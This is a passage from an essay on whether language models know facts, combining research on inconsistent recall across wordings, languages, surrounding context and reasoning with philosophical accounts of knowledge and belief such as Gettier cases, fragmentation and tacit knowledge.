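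The same could be happening in WikiProfile. A model given Love and Money as an option can recall that the band's bassist was Bobby Paterson, which is the direction in which it learned the fact. Its correct answer would then show that it can recall Paterson when given the band, which the encoding questions already test, but not that it can recall the band when given Paterson. Lin and colleagues saw the same multiple-choice pattern in the larger Llama-3-70B, but they didn't test the models in WikiProfile, so this is only a possible explanation for those models' results.

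Changing the training can reduce the reversal curse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success on reverse questions from almost zero to 50 per cent by changing its training data. Other researchers train models to fill gaps anywhere in a sentence, so the models sometimes have to predict the item that comes first.

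A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions may still not have a single record of it. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models that had learned to answer reverse questions through gap-filling. They found little evidence of one representation that served both directions, and the internal patterns looked more like a separate entry for each. Success also depended on training that required the model to predict the first item.

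### What thinking changes

Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 points on direct ones, which reduced the gap from nine points to two. This is surprising because a question about who played bass in a band has no intermediate steps to work through.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why thinking helps models recall facts. They replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, this raised accuracy from 20.6 per cent without thinking to 26.2 per cent, close to the 27.9 per cent with ordinary thinking. On 1,000 simpler questions built from templates, accuracy rose from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent, close to the 56.9 per cent with ordinary thinking.

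The repeated sentence contains no information about the answer, but each extra token gives the network more computation before it answers. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the improvement didn't come only from switching the model into its thinking mode. On SimpleQA, however, the benefit declined once the repeated text was longer than about 2,000 tokens.

Filler fell further behind thinking when Gekhman and colleagues gave the model up to 100 attempts at each question and counted a success if any answer was right. Part of thinking's advantage over filler came from related facts that the model generated along the way. Without thinking, the model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings and answered correctly. The researchers then turned thinking off and gave it the list with the tenth king removed, and it again answered correctly. When they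 gave it meaningless text of similar length, it named the seventh king.

Generated facts can also lead to wrong answers. On SimpleQA, 41.4 per cent of the answers were correct when every fact in the thinking was true, but only 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. Difficult questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. The gap shrank but didn't disappear.

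A model generates its own clues when it thinks, and a false clue can make its final answer worse. Thinking therefore differs from a longer search through fixed records.

In WikiProfile, models trained for thinking used it to recover 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20 per cent of the facts they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored. But a model may have failed only one of the four knowledge questions about an encoded fact, so thinking would need to correct only one answer. Facts that a model hasn't encoded probably need more corrections, so some difference would appear even if thinking helped in other ways.

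Their stronger evidence is that models trained for thinking gave the right answer more consistently when they used it. If thinking only made answers more varied, a model would be more likely to find the right one at least once in eight attempts, but no more likely to repeat it. Three of the Gemma 3 models showed this pattern, but they had no such training and thought only because the prompt told them to. Even in models trained for it, thinking doesn't always make answers more consistent across wordings, since the Qwen-3 models had mixed results on SimpleQA.

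### The same fact in another language

Translating a question changes almost every token in it but usually leaves the fact the same. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports a test of four open models, including Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question in each language and converted them into English. They measured how much the frequencies of the answers differed between languages with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when the frequencies are identical and reaches its maximum when the two languages have no answers in common.

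The average distance ranged from 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. By question type, it was 0.41 for occupations, 0.40 for cities of origin and 0.13 for capitals. The figures for occupations and cities of origin are difficult to interpret because different answers can both be true. Someone may be an actor and a singer, for example, or come from one city and grow up in another. The result for capitals is better evidence of inconsistent retrieval, although random sampling alone would produce some difference there too.

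*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) warns about this kind of variation. It reports that answers to the same question varied much more between runs in languages with less training text, and that testing more languages makes a conflict more likely. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of being right in each of ten languages and its errors were independent, it would be right in all ten only 35 per cent of the time.

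According to the paper, larger models still have inconsistencies between languages, but as models improve, these move to harder tasks and remain more common for rare information. A model may name the capital of France correctly in every language and still give conflicting answers about a minor politician.

A model may store a fact and still give a wrong answer when asked about it in one language. *PolyFact* (2026) describes earlier studies of models' internal activity that found two possible causes. The model may fail to connect the question to a representation shared across languages, or it may reach the right concept but fail to put it into the right words in the language of the question. PolyFact also notes that further training on translated texts can improve translation without improving factual recall across languages. A model can therefore be fluent in a language and still have trouble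 using it to answer questions about facts it learned in another.

### A database with a poor index

These results suggest a revised database metaphor, in which the model stores the facts but has a poor index. A database index works much like the index of a book. If a table of people has an index of names, a program can go straight to Eva Green's record. Without an index of birth dates, the program can still find everyone born on 6 July 1980, but it has to check every row.

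The revision predicts that a fact one prompt misses should be available through another, and the encoding questions show that it often is. It also correctly predicts that access can improve without adding new facts. After Yu and colleagues tuned Qwen3-8B on paraphrases, the number of questions it answered correctly in every wording rose, while the number it answered correctly in at least one wording fell slightly.

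Other predictions fit less well. Different indexes in a database usually lead to the same record, so correcting that record changes the result whichever index is used. Coda-Forno and colleagues' results look more like a separate entry for each direction, and each entry might need its own correction. An index of names works as well for obscure people as for famous ones, but Gemini-3-Pro recalled popular facts more reliably than rare ones.

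The revision can also explain any wrong answer after it occurs, because a defender can say that the fact was stored and the index failed. To predict a failure, we have to know how often the training text states the fact, in what order, in how many wordings and in which languages. These predictions come from how language models learn, and an engineer could make them without mentioning databases.

The metaphor is still useful for deciding what to try next. *When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* advises engineers to reword the question or add context, then offer the model several possible answers, then turn on thinking, and to search outside sources only if all of this fails. An engineer who already knows the answer can see which step worked, but a user who doesn't know it and gets a different answer at each step can't tell which is right, and may do better to search first.

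The metaphor of a database with a poor index fails most clearly when a search finds nothing. Such a database may take a long time or return no value, but it doesn't return a made-up one. In WikiProfile, vague, unverifiable and missing answers together made up less than 5 per cent of responses, so when models failed to recall a fact, they usually stated something false instead. A poor index could explain why Llama-2-7B found Eva Green's birthday with one wording and missed it with another, but not why it gave the false answer "6 February".

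## Whether an inconsistent answerer can know

On Newell's definition, GPT-4 knows a birthday if ascribing that knowledge makes its behaviour rational. Philosophers who study knowledge usually require more than this, and also ask how an answer is connected to the truth, because someone can guess the right date. A model that gives the right date when the question is worded one way and a wrong date when it is worded another way may be doing little better than guessing.

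### Justified true belief and luck

According to the traditional analysis, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it and they are justified in believing it. Jacomy and Borra illustrate the three conditions with water under a rock. Nobody can know that there is water under the rock if there is none. Someone who thinks the place is dry doesn't know about the water even if it is there. Someone stranded in the desert may believe out of desperation that there is water there, but even if they turn out to be right, they didn't know it, because their belief wasn't justified.

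Most philosophers accept that knowledge requires all three conditions, but few now think they are enough. The usual counterexamples are named after Edmund Gettier, who made them famous in 1963. In one that Jacomy and Borra quote, travellers on a hot day see what looks like water. They are seeing a mirage, but when they reach the spot they find water under a rock. Their belief was true and they had a reason for it, but they were right by accident. Philosophers call this epistemic luck, and most think it rules out knowledge.

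One proposed remedy is the safety condition, which says that people know something only if they could not easily have been wrong. Suppose a clock stopped at three o'clock yesterday, and someone who has always found it accurate looks at it at exactly three today. Their belief about the time is true, and they have good reason to trust the clock. But if they had looked five minutes later, they would have been wrong, so the belief isn't safe.

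This condition has to be stated carefully for birthdays. Eva Green's birthday doesn't change, so the belief that she was born on 6 July 1980 could not easily have been false, even if someone drew the date out of a hat. But that person could easily have drawn a wrong date. Many philosophers therefore ask whether the same method could easily have produced a false answer. Asking a language model the same question in different words roughly tests this.

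### From consistent answers to knowledge

Jacomy and Borra use these ideas to argue that language models know some facts and not others:

1. A model believes whatever its outputs assert as true.
2. It knows a fact if it has a true belief about it that is justified and isn't right by luck.
3. If its answers to equivalent prompts conflict, any right answer among them is a matter of luck, so the belief isn't justified.
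4. If its answers all agree, luck can't explain why they are right, so the belief is justified.
5. GPT-4 gave the correct birth date for Steve Jobs in all 32 wordings, so it knows when he was born. It doesn't know the birthdays on which it wavered, even if some of those answers were correct.

The first step is a stipulation. Jacomy and Borra need some stand-in for belief to apply the traditional analysis to a model, and theirs requires no conscious experience. Oddly, this means Llama-2-7B believes both that Green was born in February and that she was born in March. They can accept this because they use "belief" only to pick out the statements that might count as knowledge, and contradictory statements then fail at step 3. We can test the other steps without settling whether a model has beliefs in any fuller sense.

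### Whether one wrong answer is too many

People who know a fact can still fail to produce it. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia may say "Sydney" in a hurry, and most people have had a familiar name on the tip of their tongue. *Critique of some recent philosophy of LLMs minds*, a post on the Alignment Forum, similarly argues that people make mistakes in every kind of reasoning, especially when drunk or sleepy, yet nobody concludes that they lack the ability to reason. The post therefore regards counting a model's mistakes as a dead end.

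Taken strictly, step 3 is much harsher than this. One wrong date across 32 wordings would mean that the model doesn't know the birthday, a standard few people would meet for their friends' birthdays. If a model had a 99 per cent chance of giving the right date for each wording, and its errors were independent, it would pass the test for only 72 per cent of the facts.

A defender of the argument can reply that slips have a recognisable pattern. Someone who slips normally gives the right answer, and something other than the question, such as being in a hurry, explains the exception. They usually correct themselves when they think again. None of this fits Llama-2-7B's outputs about Green. Only one of them contained the right date, so there was no settled answer for the others to depart from.

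This reply works for Green, but it means step 3 should require a large majority of answers to agree, not all of them. Jacomy and Borra treat an index of 80 per cent as good enough when they compare consistency with correctness. If every output contains a date, at least 29 of the 32 must agree to reach 80 per cent. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since little separates 28 matching answers from 29, but the ordinary word "know" has no sharp boundary either.

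A wrong answer is also weaker evidence of ignorance if the person misunderstood the question. A Parisian who can't follow English may know Green's birthday but fail to give it when asked in English. With a language model, misunderstanding and failed recall are hard to tell apart, but a model that interprets "precise" correctly is unlikely to misinterpret "exact".

Another objection is that justification might come from where the model learned the fact. People who read a date in a reliable book may be justified in believing it even if they later have trouble recalling it. Jacomy and Borra consider a similar justification, based on the model's training and the prompt. But training loses details, so it is hard to show that it justifies a particular output. They therefore look for justification outside the model, in the agreement between its answers. This is a reason to prefer a test that people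 can carry out, but it doesn't show that a model with a good source and patchy recall has no justification.

### Consistent answers that are right by luck

A more serious problem with step 4 is that, although agreement shows that an answer is stable, a stable answer can have nothing to do with the truth. Someone who looks at the stopped clock a hundred times will get the same answer every time. If they stop looking after a few seconds, all the answers may be correct, but only by luck.

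GPT-4's unanimous but wrong birthdays don't contradict the argument, because step 2 requires the answer to be true, and a consistent answer can still be false. Falcon-7B's one correct birthday among 20 unanimous ones is a harder case. Steps 4 and 5 imply that Falcon knows that person's birthday. But a method that gives 19 wrong answers out of 20 could very easily have been wrong about the twentieth, so the correct answer looks like luck.

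Consistent answers can also hide a Gettier case. Suppose a website confuses an obscure singer with someone who happens to share her birthday, and a model learns the date from that site. The model might give the right date however the question is worded, but only because of a coincidence. Rewording the question can't reveal this, because the accident happened before training.

Jacomy and Borra partly answer this by acknowledging that their verdicts depend on the procedure for excluding luck, and that models would count as knowing less under a stricter one. One improvement would be to accept agreement among a model's answers as evidence only if its unanimous answers to similar questions are usually right. GPT-4 would pass this test on Steve Jobs, and Falcon would fail it.

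With this improvement, reliability now supplies the justification, and agreement is only a sign of reliability. This raises the question of which answers are similar enough to count together when measuring reliability. For example, GPT-4's unanimous answers may well be right more often for people as famous as Jobs than for obscure ones. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects any account that bases knowledge on the reliability of a method.

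Sensitivity, another remedy Jacomy and Borra mention, helps explain what agreement leaves out. A belief is sensitive if the person wouldn't have held it had it been false. If Jobs had been born a day later, his biographies would have given a different date, and GPT-4 would presumably have learned that one. We have no such reason to think Falcon's one correct unanimous answer would have changed if the fact had been different. Researchers could test this by changing a fact in the training text and retraining the model, which is practical for small models and invented people but not for GPT-4 and Steve Jobs.

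### Which rewordings count

A perfect score also depends on which wordings the tester tries. GPT-4 might give the same date for someone on all 32 prompts, which are variations of one English sentence, and still give a different date in Amharic or in reply to a casual question halfway through a conversation. If so, adding that one prompt to the test would change the result from knowing the date to not knowing it, although the model had not changed.

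The best reply is that any judgement about luck involves a similar choice, because whether someone could easily have been wrong depends on which other situations are close enough to matter. A driver can know that the road ahead is clear even though a skilled illusionist could have fooled her, as long as no illusionists are at work nearby. For a language model, replacing one common word with its synonym is clearly a close case, since users choose between synonyms without thinking.

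The paraphrases that caused errors in Yu and colleagues' study, some of which misled GPT-5, are more like the illusionist. If these count as close cases, GPT-5 knows much less than its ordinary scores suggest. If only wordings that people commonly use count, the gap is probably smaller. "GPT-5 knows this fact" is therefore incomplete unless the speaker has some range of questions in mind.

### When the surrounding text changes

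The text around a question can matter as much as its wording. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) began with 995 questions that Alibaba's Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. They showed the model a made-up discussion in which other AI agents all gave the same plausible wrong answer. One question asked for the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. The model had always answered Marcelo Viana, but it switched to Jacob Palis when the other agents gave that name. Across all the questions, accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 per cent.

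The 30 answers came from repeating one wording with random sampling, so they don't directly test whether answers agree across different wordings. They do show that an answer can be perfectly stable across repeated samples and still change when something else does.

Xu and colleagues suspected that an answer is more robust if the model also knows related facts. They built a set of 2,000 questions, each with about eight "neighbour" questions about the correct answer. For Viana, these might ask about his profession or his nationality. If p is the share of right answers to the main question and pᵢ is the share for neighbour question i, the score for a fact with m neighbours is

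S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Suppose a model always answers the main question correctly, and answers three neighbour questions correctly 90, 80 and 30 per cent of the time. Its score is the cube root of the product of those three rates (0.216), which is 0.6. If we only repeated the main question, the model would score 1.

They tested four models on questions that each model had always answered correctly. Interference reduced accuracy in every model, but more for facts with low scores:

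| Model | Accuracy lost, highest-scoring 35% (%) | Accuracy lost, lowest-scoring 35% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-30B with thinking | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.7 | 28.3 |

These losses are much smaller than the fall to 33.8 per cent, partly because they come from a single piece of interference. But even when all the other agents were wrong, Qwen3-30B was right 81 per cent of the time on high-scoring facts and 62 per cent of the time on low-scoring ones, so the opening experiment seems to be an unusually bad case.

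The high-scoring facts were also better known and easier, according to ratings by another language model. Part of the difference between the columns may therefore come from fame rather than from knowing related facts. Fame was also associated with stable answers in the birthday experiment.

A model that changes its answer in this way may still have known the fact before. People also change their answers under social pressure. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, many participants gave an obviously wrong answer about the lengths of lines after everyone else in the room had given it. Changing one's mind can even be reasonable. Someone who hears six apparently well-informed colleagues say "Palis" has some reason to doubt their own memory. Philosophers call such information a defeater, because it can take away knowledge that a person had.

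Some of the interfering text gave the model no reason to change its answer. If the right answer was Newton, for example, the added text might contain true statements about Leibniz without mentioning the question. As the amount of this text increased, accuracy fell sharply on low-scoring facts but stayed fairly stable on high-scoring ones. This is stronger evidence against knowledge, since a person who knows that the answer is Newton shouldn't change it because of true statements about someone else. This kind of interference is also closer to ordinary use, because a web search often adds text about the wrong person to a prompt.

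When Xu and colleagues asked the models to reconsider their answers, the models recovered some of the lost accuracy in nearly every test. For Qwen3-30B's low-scoring facts, the loss fell from 28.8 to 16.0 per cent. These errors look more like slips than Llama-2-7B's answers about birthdays do. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped less reliably and sometimes increased the loss.

They also taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts that it had initially got wrong. Training on paraphrased questions and answers raised its accuracy to 92.4 per cent, but it averaged only 30.9 per cent with interference. A second method, which trained the model to give the same answer whatever text came before the question, produced about the same accuracy without interference and 60.6 per cent with it. A model can therefore learn to answer many rewordings of a question and still often fail under interference, so a tester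 who varies only the wording may overestimate what the model knows.

### Five definitions of knowledge

Justified true belief is only one definition of knowledge that people might apply to a model. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) ask whether GPT-4 can be said to know that the Earth is round, and adapt five definitions from philosophy to language models. They find that researchers who study these models often use "knowledge" in ways that don't match those definitions.

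| Definition | What knowledge requires | A model that is right on some phrasings only |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | A true belief that fits with the other things the model believes | Doesn't know, if its other answers contradict the right one |
| Justified true belief | A true belief with a justification | Depends on whether the justification is agreement, reliability or a good source |
| Knowledge as a basic state | A state of its own, which isn't built out of belief and other parts | May know and fail to show it |
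| Intellectual virtue | A true belief that comes from a good intellectual trait, such as care for the truth | Probably doesn't know, and might not even if it were consistent |
| Predictive success | A belief that leads to correct predictions | Knows to the extent that it succeeds |

The true-belief definition does not require justification, but it requires more of belief. A model that believes Green was born on 6 July should also accept that she was born in July, and an output that gives March conflicts with this. Inconsistent retrieval therefore counts against the model having the belief, even before considering whether its correct answers are lucky. A defender of the model could reply that people also hold inconsistent beliefs without losing all their knowledge, so the definition should tolerate some conflict.

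The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that knowledge is a basic state that can't be broken down into belief plus something else. For a language model, this suggests looking for a distinct internal state that holds the facts it knows. WikiProfile's results are consistent with such a state, because GPT-5 often failed to answer a question about a fact that it could supply in another context. But they don't show that the state exists, and without a way to identify it, we can't use this definition to tell whether a particular wrong answer reflects ignorance or poor access.

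A different kind of test is whether the answerer deserves credit for intellectual virtue. A careful historian who checks a date deserves credit for getting it right, but a model that gives the right date only when the prompt says "exact" doesn't seem to. Consistency alone wouldn't earn the model that credit, because its answers might all agree for reasons unrelated to any concern for the truth. Training a model to be accurate might give it something that works like such a concern, but that claim needs its own argument.

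Predictive success is the most lenient criterion of knowledge for an inconsistent model and the closest to how engineers already measure knowledge. It lets us say that GPT-4.1 knows an answer under some phrasings and not under others, without deciding what it "really" knows. But users can then no longer tell from "the model knows this" whether they can rely on the answer to their own question.

### A single cause behind different wordings

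All these tests mainly measure what a model does. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, examines how the network produces its answers. She applies the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge, which places it between explicit knowledge, such as a rule written in a database, and mere conformity, where a system's behaviour happens to match a rule.

Her example is a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. It may complete both "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" with "Paris". If the network memorised each sentence separately, it merely conforms to the rule that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. It has tacit knowledge of this fact only if one internal mechanism helps to produce all the answers that express it. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by changing the mechanism behind one answer. The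 other answers should change too if they share that mechanism, and stay the same if each was memorised separately.

Davies thought that neural networks with many-valued, overlapping representations would fail this test. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases share no identical feature that could trigger the same mechanism. Budding replies that the representations don't have to be identical. Language models place inputs with similar meanings close together, and this can be enough to send those inputs through the same process.

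As evidence, Budding cites the editing experiments by Meng and colleagues. When they edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, the change carried over to paraphrases, and the model even described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. Budding calls the evidence convincing but preliminary. One reason for caution is that an edit might create a new common cause instead of altering an existing one. This possibility is harder to dismiss because Hase and colleagues found that tracing results barely predict which layer is best to edit.

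Inconsistent retrieval doesn't rule out tacit knowledge, because a shared mechanism can influence every answer without fully determining it. Most of the full dates that Llama-2-7B gave for Green had the right year. Perhaps one mechanism pushed all the answers towards 1980, while small differences in wording determined the month. The model would then tacitly know the year but not the birthday. This is a conjecture, since nobody has looked for such a mechanism, but it shows how, on this account, a model could tacitly know part of a fact.

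Tacit knowledge may not count as knowledge in the ordinary sense. Critics point out that people can use their beliefs in many situations, whereas a tacit rule of grammar affects little besides how someone forms sentences. Budding leaves this dispute aside and uses the term mainly to explain a model's behaviour.

### A separate kind of knowledge, or none

In *From Task Structures to World Models* (2024), the psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which comes from success at generating the next token in particular tasks, and contrast it with the "worldly" knowledge that people have. They think models might also acquire some worldly knowledge, because doing a task well may require representing the things in the world that the task is about.

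Inconsistent retrieval is less puzzling for instrumental knowledge than for ordinary knowledge. If knowledge is tied to success at a task, a model can be good at completing one sentence about Green's birth and bad at completing another. But the concept then leaves open whether the model grasps the fact that both sentences are about, which is what matters to most users.

Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, reject the proposal altogether. "The map does not know the way home," they write, and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. Only the people who make and use these tools have knowledge. They think a language model is the same sort of tool, one that performs people's tasks and has none of its own, so it isn't an agent and can't know anything.

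They also deny that prediction could ever amount to understanding. Someone who watches coloured lights on a wall change from green to yellow to red can soon predict the next colour, but may not know that a traffic light outside produces the pattern and that the pattern would stop without it. They argue that people learn about causes by acting in the world and seeing what difference their actions make.

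The traffic-light example is a good reason not to infer an understanding of causes from successful prediction alone. It is less decisive about whether a model can know a birthday, because a person can know Green's date of birth after reading it once, without understanding any causes or being able to change the date. Goddu and colleagues could reply that this person already understands what people, births and dates are, and that a model has no such understanding to connect the date to.

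Jacomy and Borra's denial doesn't depend on inconsistent retrieval. On their view, a model that gave the right birthday in every wording would still be a tool, so it would know no more than Llama-2-7B does. The disagreement with them is therefore about whether a language model is the kind of thing that can know, and more tests of its answers won't settle that. Calling a model a tool doesn't settle it either. A hired translator also performs other people's tasks, and we don't doubt that she knows the languages, so doing someone else's work doesn't prevent someone from knowing things. But the translator also has goals of her own, so the comparison leaves open whether a system without any could know something.

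## Whether an inconsistent answerer has beliefs

Jacomy and Borra stipulate that a model believes whatever its outputs assert. By that definition, Llama-2-7B has several conflicting beliefs about Eva Green's birthday. If a friend gave us three different dates within a minute, we would conclude that she had no view about the date and was saying whatever came to mind, not that she had three beliefs.

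A statement is often good evidence of belief, but people also make statements when guessing, joking or acting in a play. To tell the difference, we check whether a statement fits with what the person says and does at other times. Llama-2-7B's statements about Green's birthday don't fit with each other.

### Coherence as a condition of belief

The philosopher Donald Davidson treated coherence as part of what belief is. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) summarise his view in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, we can make sense of someone as having beliefs only if those beliefs form a largely coherent system. Someone who thinks that Green was born in July normally also thinks that she wasn't born in March and that her birthday comes after June. Without enough of these related beliefs, it is unclear whether the original thought is about July.

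Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether something inside a language model is like a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it is close to logically consistent, and rewording a sentence doesn't change it.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way for every subject, from cities to numbers.
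- Use: the model draws on it when producing its output.

They apply these standards to a model's internal activity because the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't work on models. Economists, for example, can pay people for accurate forecasts, but they can't pay a model. Researchers can see all of a model's internal activity, but they can easily misread it. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that seemed to identify true statements of common facts more than 80 per cent of the time. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently detected something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences.

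On this approach, Green's conflicting birthdays don't settle whether Llama-2-7B has a belief about her. A probe might find the same date, 6 July, represented internally for all 32 outputs. The representation would then be coherent but do badly on use, because it would have little influence on the dates the model gave.

### Irrational or not subject to reason at all

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) separates two questions about a model that contradicts itself. The first is whether the model has any states to which the norm that beliefs should cohere applies. The second, which arises only if it does, is whether the model meets that norm. The paper draws this distinction by contrasting a person, who is irrational if their beliefs contradict each other, with a toaster, to which the standards of rationality don't apply.

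They don't think that giving correct answers is enough for belief. We can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow believes anything. Even an internal state that represents the world may not be a belief. If I imagine that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, my imagining isn't defective just because it is false, but believing it would be, because truth is the standard that a belief has to meet.

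Hofweber and colleagues argue that pretraining sets a standard other than truth for a model's internal states. It trains the model to estimate the probabilities of the next token in the training text, so an internal state works properly if it helps with that. A false but simple picture of the world might help more than a true one, and it would then not be defective. A pretrained model could therefore represent the world in detail without believing anything.

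Tuning can change this, because people who rate a model's responses can reward truthful ones. Training then selects internal states partly for their contribution to truth, and on this account those states can become beliefs. The norm of coherence would apply to them, so a tuned model that gave three birthdays for one person could be irrational in the way a person can.

One weakness of this argument is that raters reward what they take to be true and may not check an obscure birthday. The argument about pretraining is also questionable. In reply to Shanahan, Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, yet we track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce. If the original target of selection set the standard for internal states, human beliefs would only have to be useful for reproduction. Hofweber and colleagues could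 answer that human beliefs acquired truth as their standard in some other way, but they would then have to explain why pretraining can't have the same effect.

### Available but not accessible

The best defence of the knowing-agent metaphor is that people are inconsistent too. If belief required perfect coherence, nobody would have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that people are only coherent enough for the concept of belief to be useful. The defence therefore depends on whether models are inconsistent in similar ways to people.

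Some human inconsistency comes from memory. *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966) reports an experiment in which people learned lists of 12, 24 or 48 words, grouped into named categories of one, two or four words. They then tried to recall the words, with or without seeing the category names. Those who saw the names recalled more words, and the difference was larger for longer lists and smaller categories.

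The people without category names must have stored many words they failed to produce. Tulving and Pearlstone called such words available but not accessible. Calderon and colleagues' WikiProfile draws much the same distinction for models, between encoding and recall.

Human recall also varies when the request stays the same. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment by Tulving in which people studied a list of words and then tried to recall it three times in a row. They recalled only about half of the words all three times.

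Recognising an answer can even be harder than producing it. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had 16 people learn 48 pairs of words until they made no mistakes on two trials. When he then tested whether they could recognise the second word of each pair, they missed about 10 per cent, so the first word had been a better cue than the answer itself. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3-8B, which could produce names from the descriptions it had learned but did little better than chance at choosing them from a list.

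These experiments weaken the claim that a believer must give the right answer whenever asked. But they measure whether people recall a word, and someone who forgets a word on one test and remembers it on the next hasn't contradicted themselves. The models in WikiProfile, however, usually stated something false when they failed to recall a fact.

### Beliefs in fragments

People sometimes hold beliefs that contradict each other. In 1982, the philosopher David Lewis gave an example from his own life. He had thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. His explanation was that his beliefs were divided into fragments, and that he acted on different fragments in different situations. On this account, someone can hold contradictory beliefs without believing the contradiction itself.

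Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, develop the idea with the case of Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. When asked who lives in 23-H, he says that he knows, but he can't produce the name.

If we say that Jack believes the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden, we predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't, we predict that he can answer neither. He can answer only one, so Elga and Rayo conclude that a description of his mind has to include the conditions under which he can use each piece of information. They put this in an "access table", with one row for each condition.

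A model can have a very similar table. The right-hand column below uses Lin and colleagues' scores for Llama-3-8B after training on sentences that name invented people before describing them.

| The question | What Jack can produce | What Llama-3-8B can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the name and asks for the apartment or description | "23-H" | The description (score 94.4) |
| Gives the apartment or description and asks for the name | Nothing relevant | Almost never the right name (score 2.7) |

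Two rows are enough to predict how the model will answer questions about everyone in the training set. The table for Green's birthday would be much less useful. It would need one row for "precise", another for "exact" and another for the first prompt without its capital letter, and none of these rows would help us predict the next. Elga and Rayo warn that the conditions have to be specific enough to account for the behaviour but general enough to describe it systematically. Otherwise, the table merely lists what someone does.

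Fragmentation therefore explains inconsistent retrieval well when access depends on something we can specify in advance, such as the order in which the training text states a fact or the language of the question. It explains little when swapping a word in the question for a synonym changes the answer.

Describing something with an access table doesn't show that it has beliefs. Elga and Rayo introduce the idea with two phone books that contain the same entries, one sorted by name and the other by number. A caller can quickly look up who has a given number only in the second, but neither book believes its entries. An access table predicts behaviour only when someone uses the information to pursue their goals, so a defender of the knowing-agent metaphor still has to show that the model uses information this way.

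The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel offers another way to describe such cases. He thinks of belief as a cluster of dispositions to say, do, think and feel certain things. Someone who has only some of them may be in between believing and not believing. For example, you might be slowly forgetting an old classmate's surname, so that you can still pick it out of a list but can recall it unaided only on a good day. On Schwitzgebel's view, once we have described what you can and can't do, there needn't be a further fact about whether you really believe that this was her name.

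Most of the full dates that Llama-2-7B gives for Green have the right year, so its answers are quite close to those of someone who believes that she was born in 1980. But it is nowhere near believing the full date. Describing how close it comes to believing each part of the date fits the evidence better than saying that it holds a dozen contradictory beliefs. However, answers are only one part of Schwitzgebel's cluster, and a model may lack the feelings and private thoughts altogether.

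Fragmentation is also disputed as an account of human belief. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers it a promising explanation of why people miss consequences of what they know, such as an easy checkmate after a chess move, but calls it a crude simplification.

### Where the likeness ends

The first difference is what triggers the failure. Jack's success depends on whether the question gives him the name or the apartment number, and Tulving and Pearlstone's participants did better when they saw the category names. In both cases, one question gives the person more help than the other. Replacing "precise" with "exact" doesn't change how much help the question gives. Wording can influence people's difficult judgements, but it would be strange if it changed the birthday they gave for a friend.

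People also often notice when their recall fails. Jack says he knows the name even though he can't produce it, and Koriat (1995) describes the common experience of feeling sure that a forgotten name will come back. By contrast, only a minority of Llama-2-7B's outputs about Green described the date as unknown.

We shouldn't exaggerate this difference. Koriat (1993) argues that the feeling of knowing comes from whatever related information turns up during the attempt to remember, correct or not, rather than from directly inspecting memory. People can therefore be wrong about what they know, and Lewis didn't notice for some time that his beliefs about Princeton conflicted.

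When he did notice, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west, and he could use the corrected belief from then on. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Rayo and Elga argue that rationality requires people to engage often in trains of thought that bring the fragments together, though it doesn't require them to see every consequence of their beliefs.

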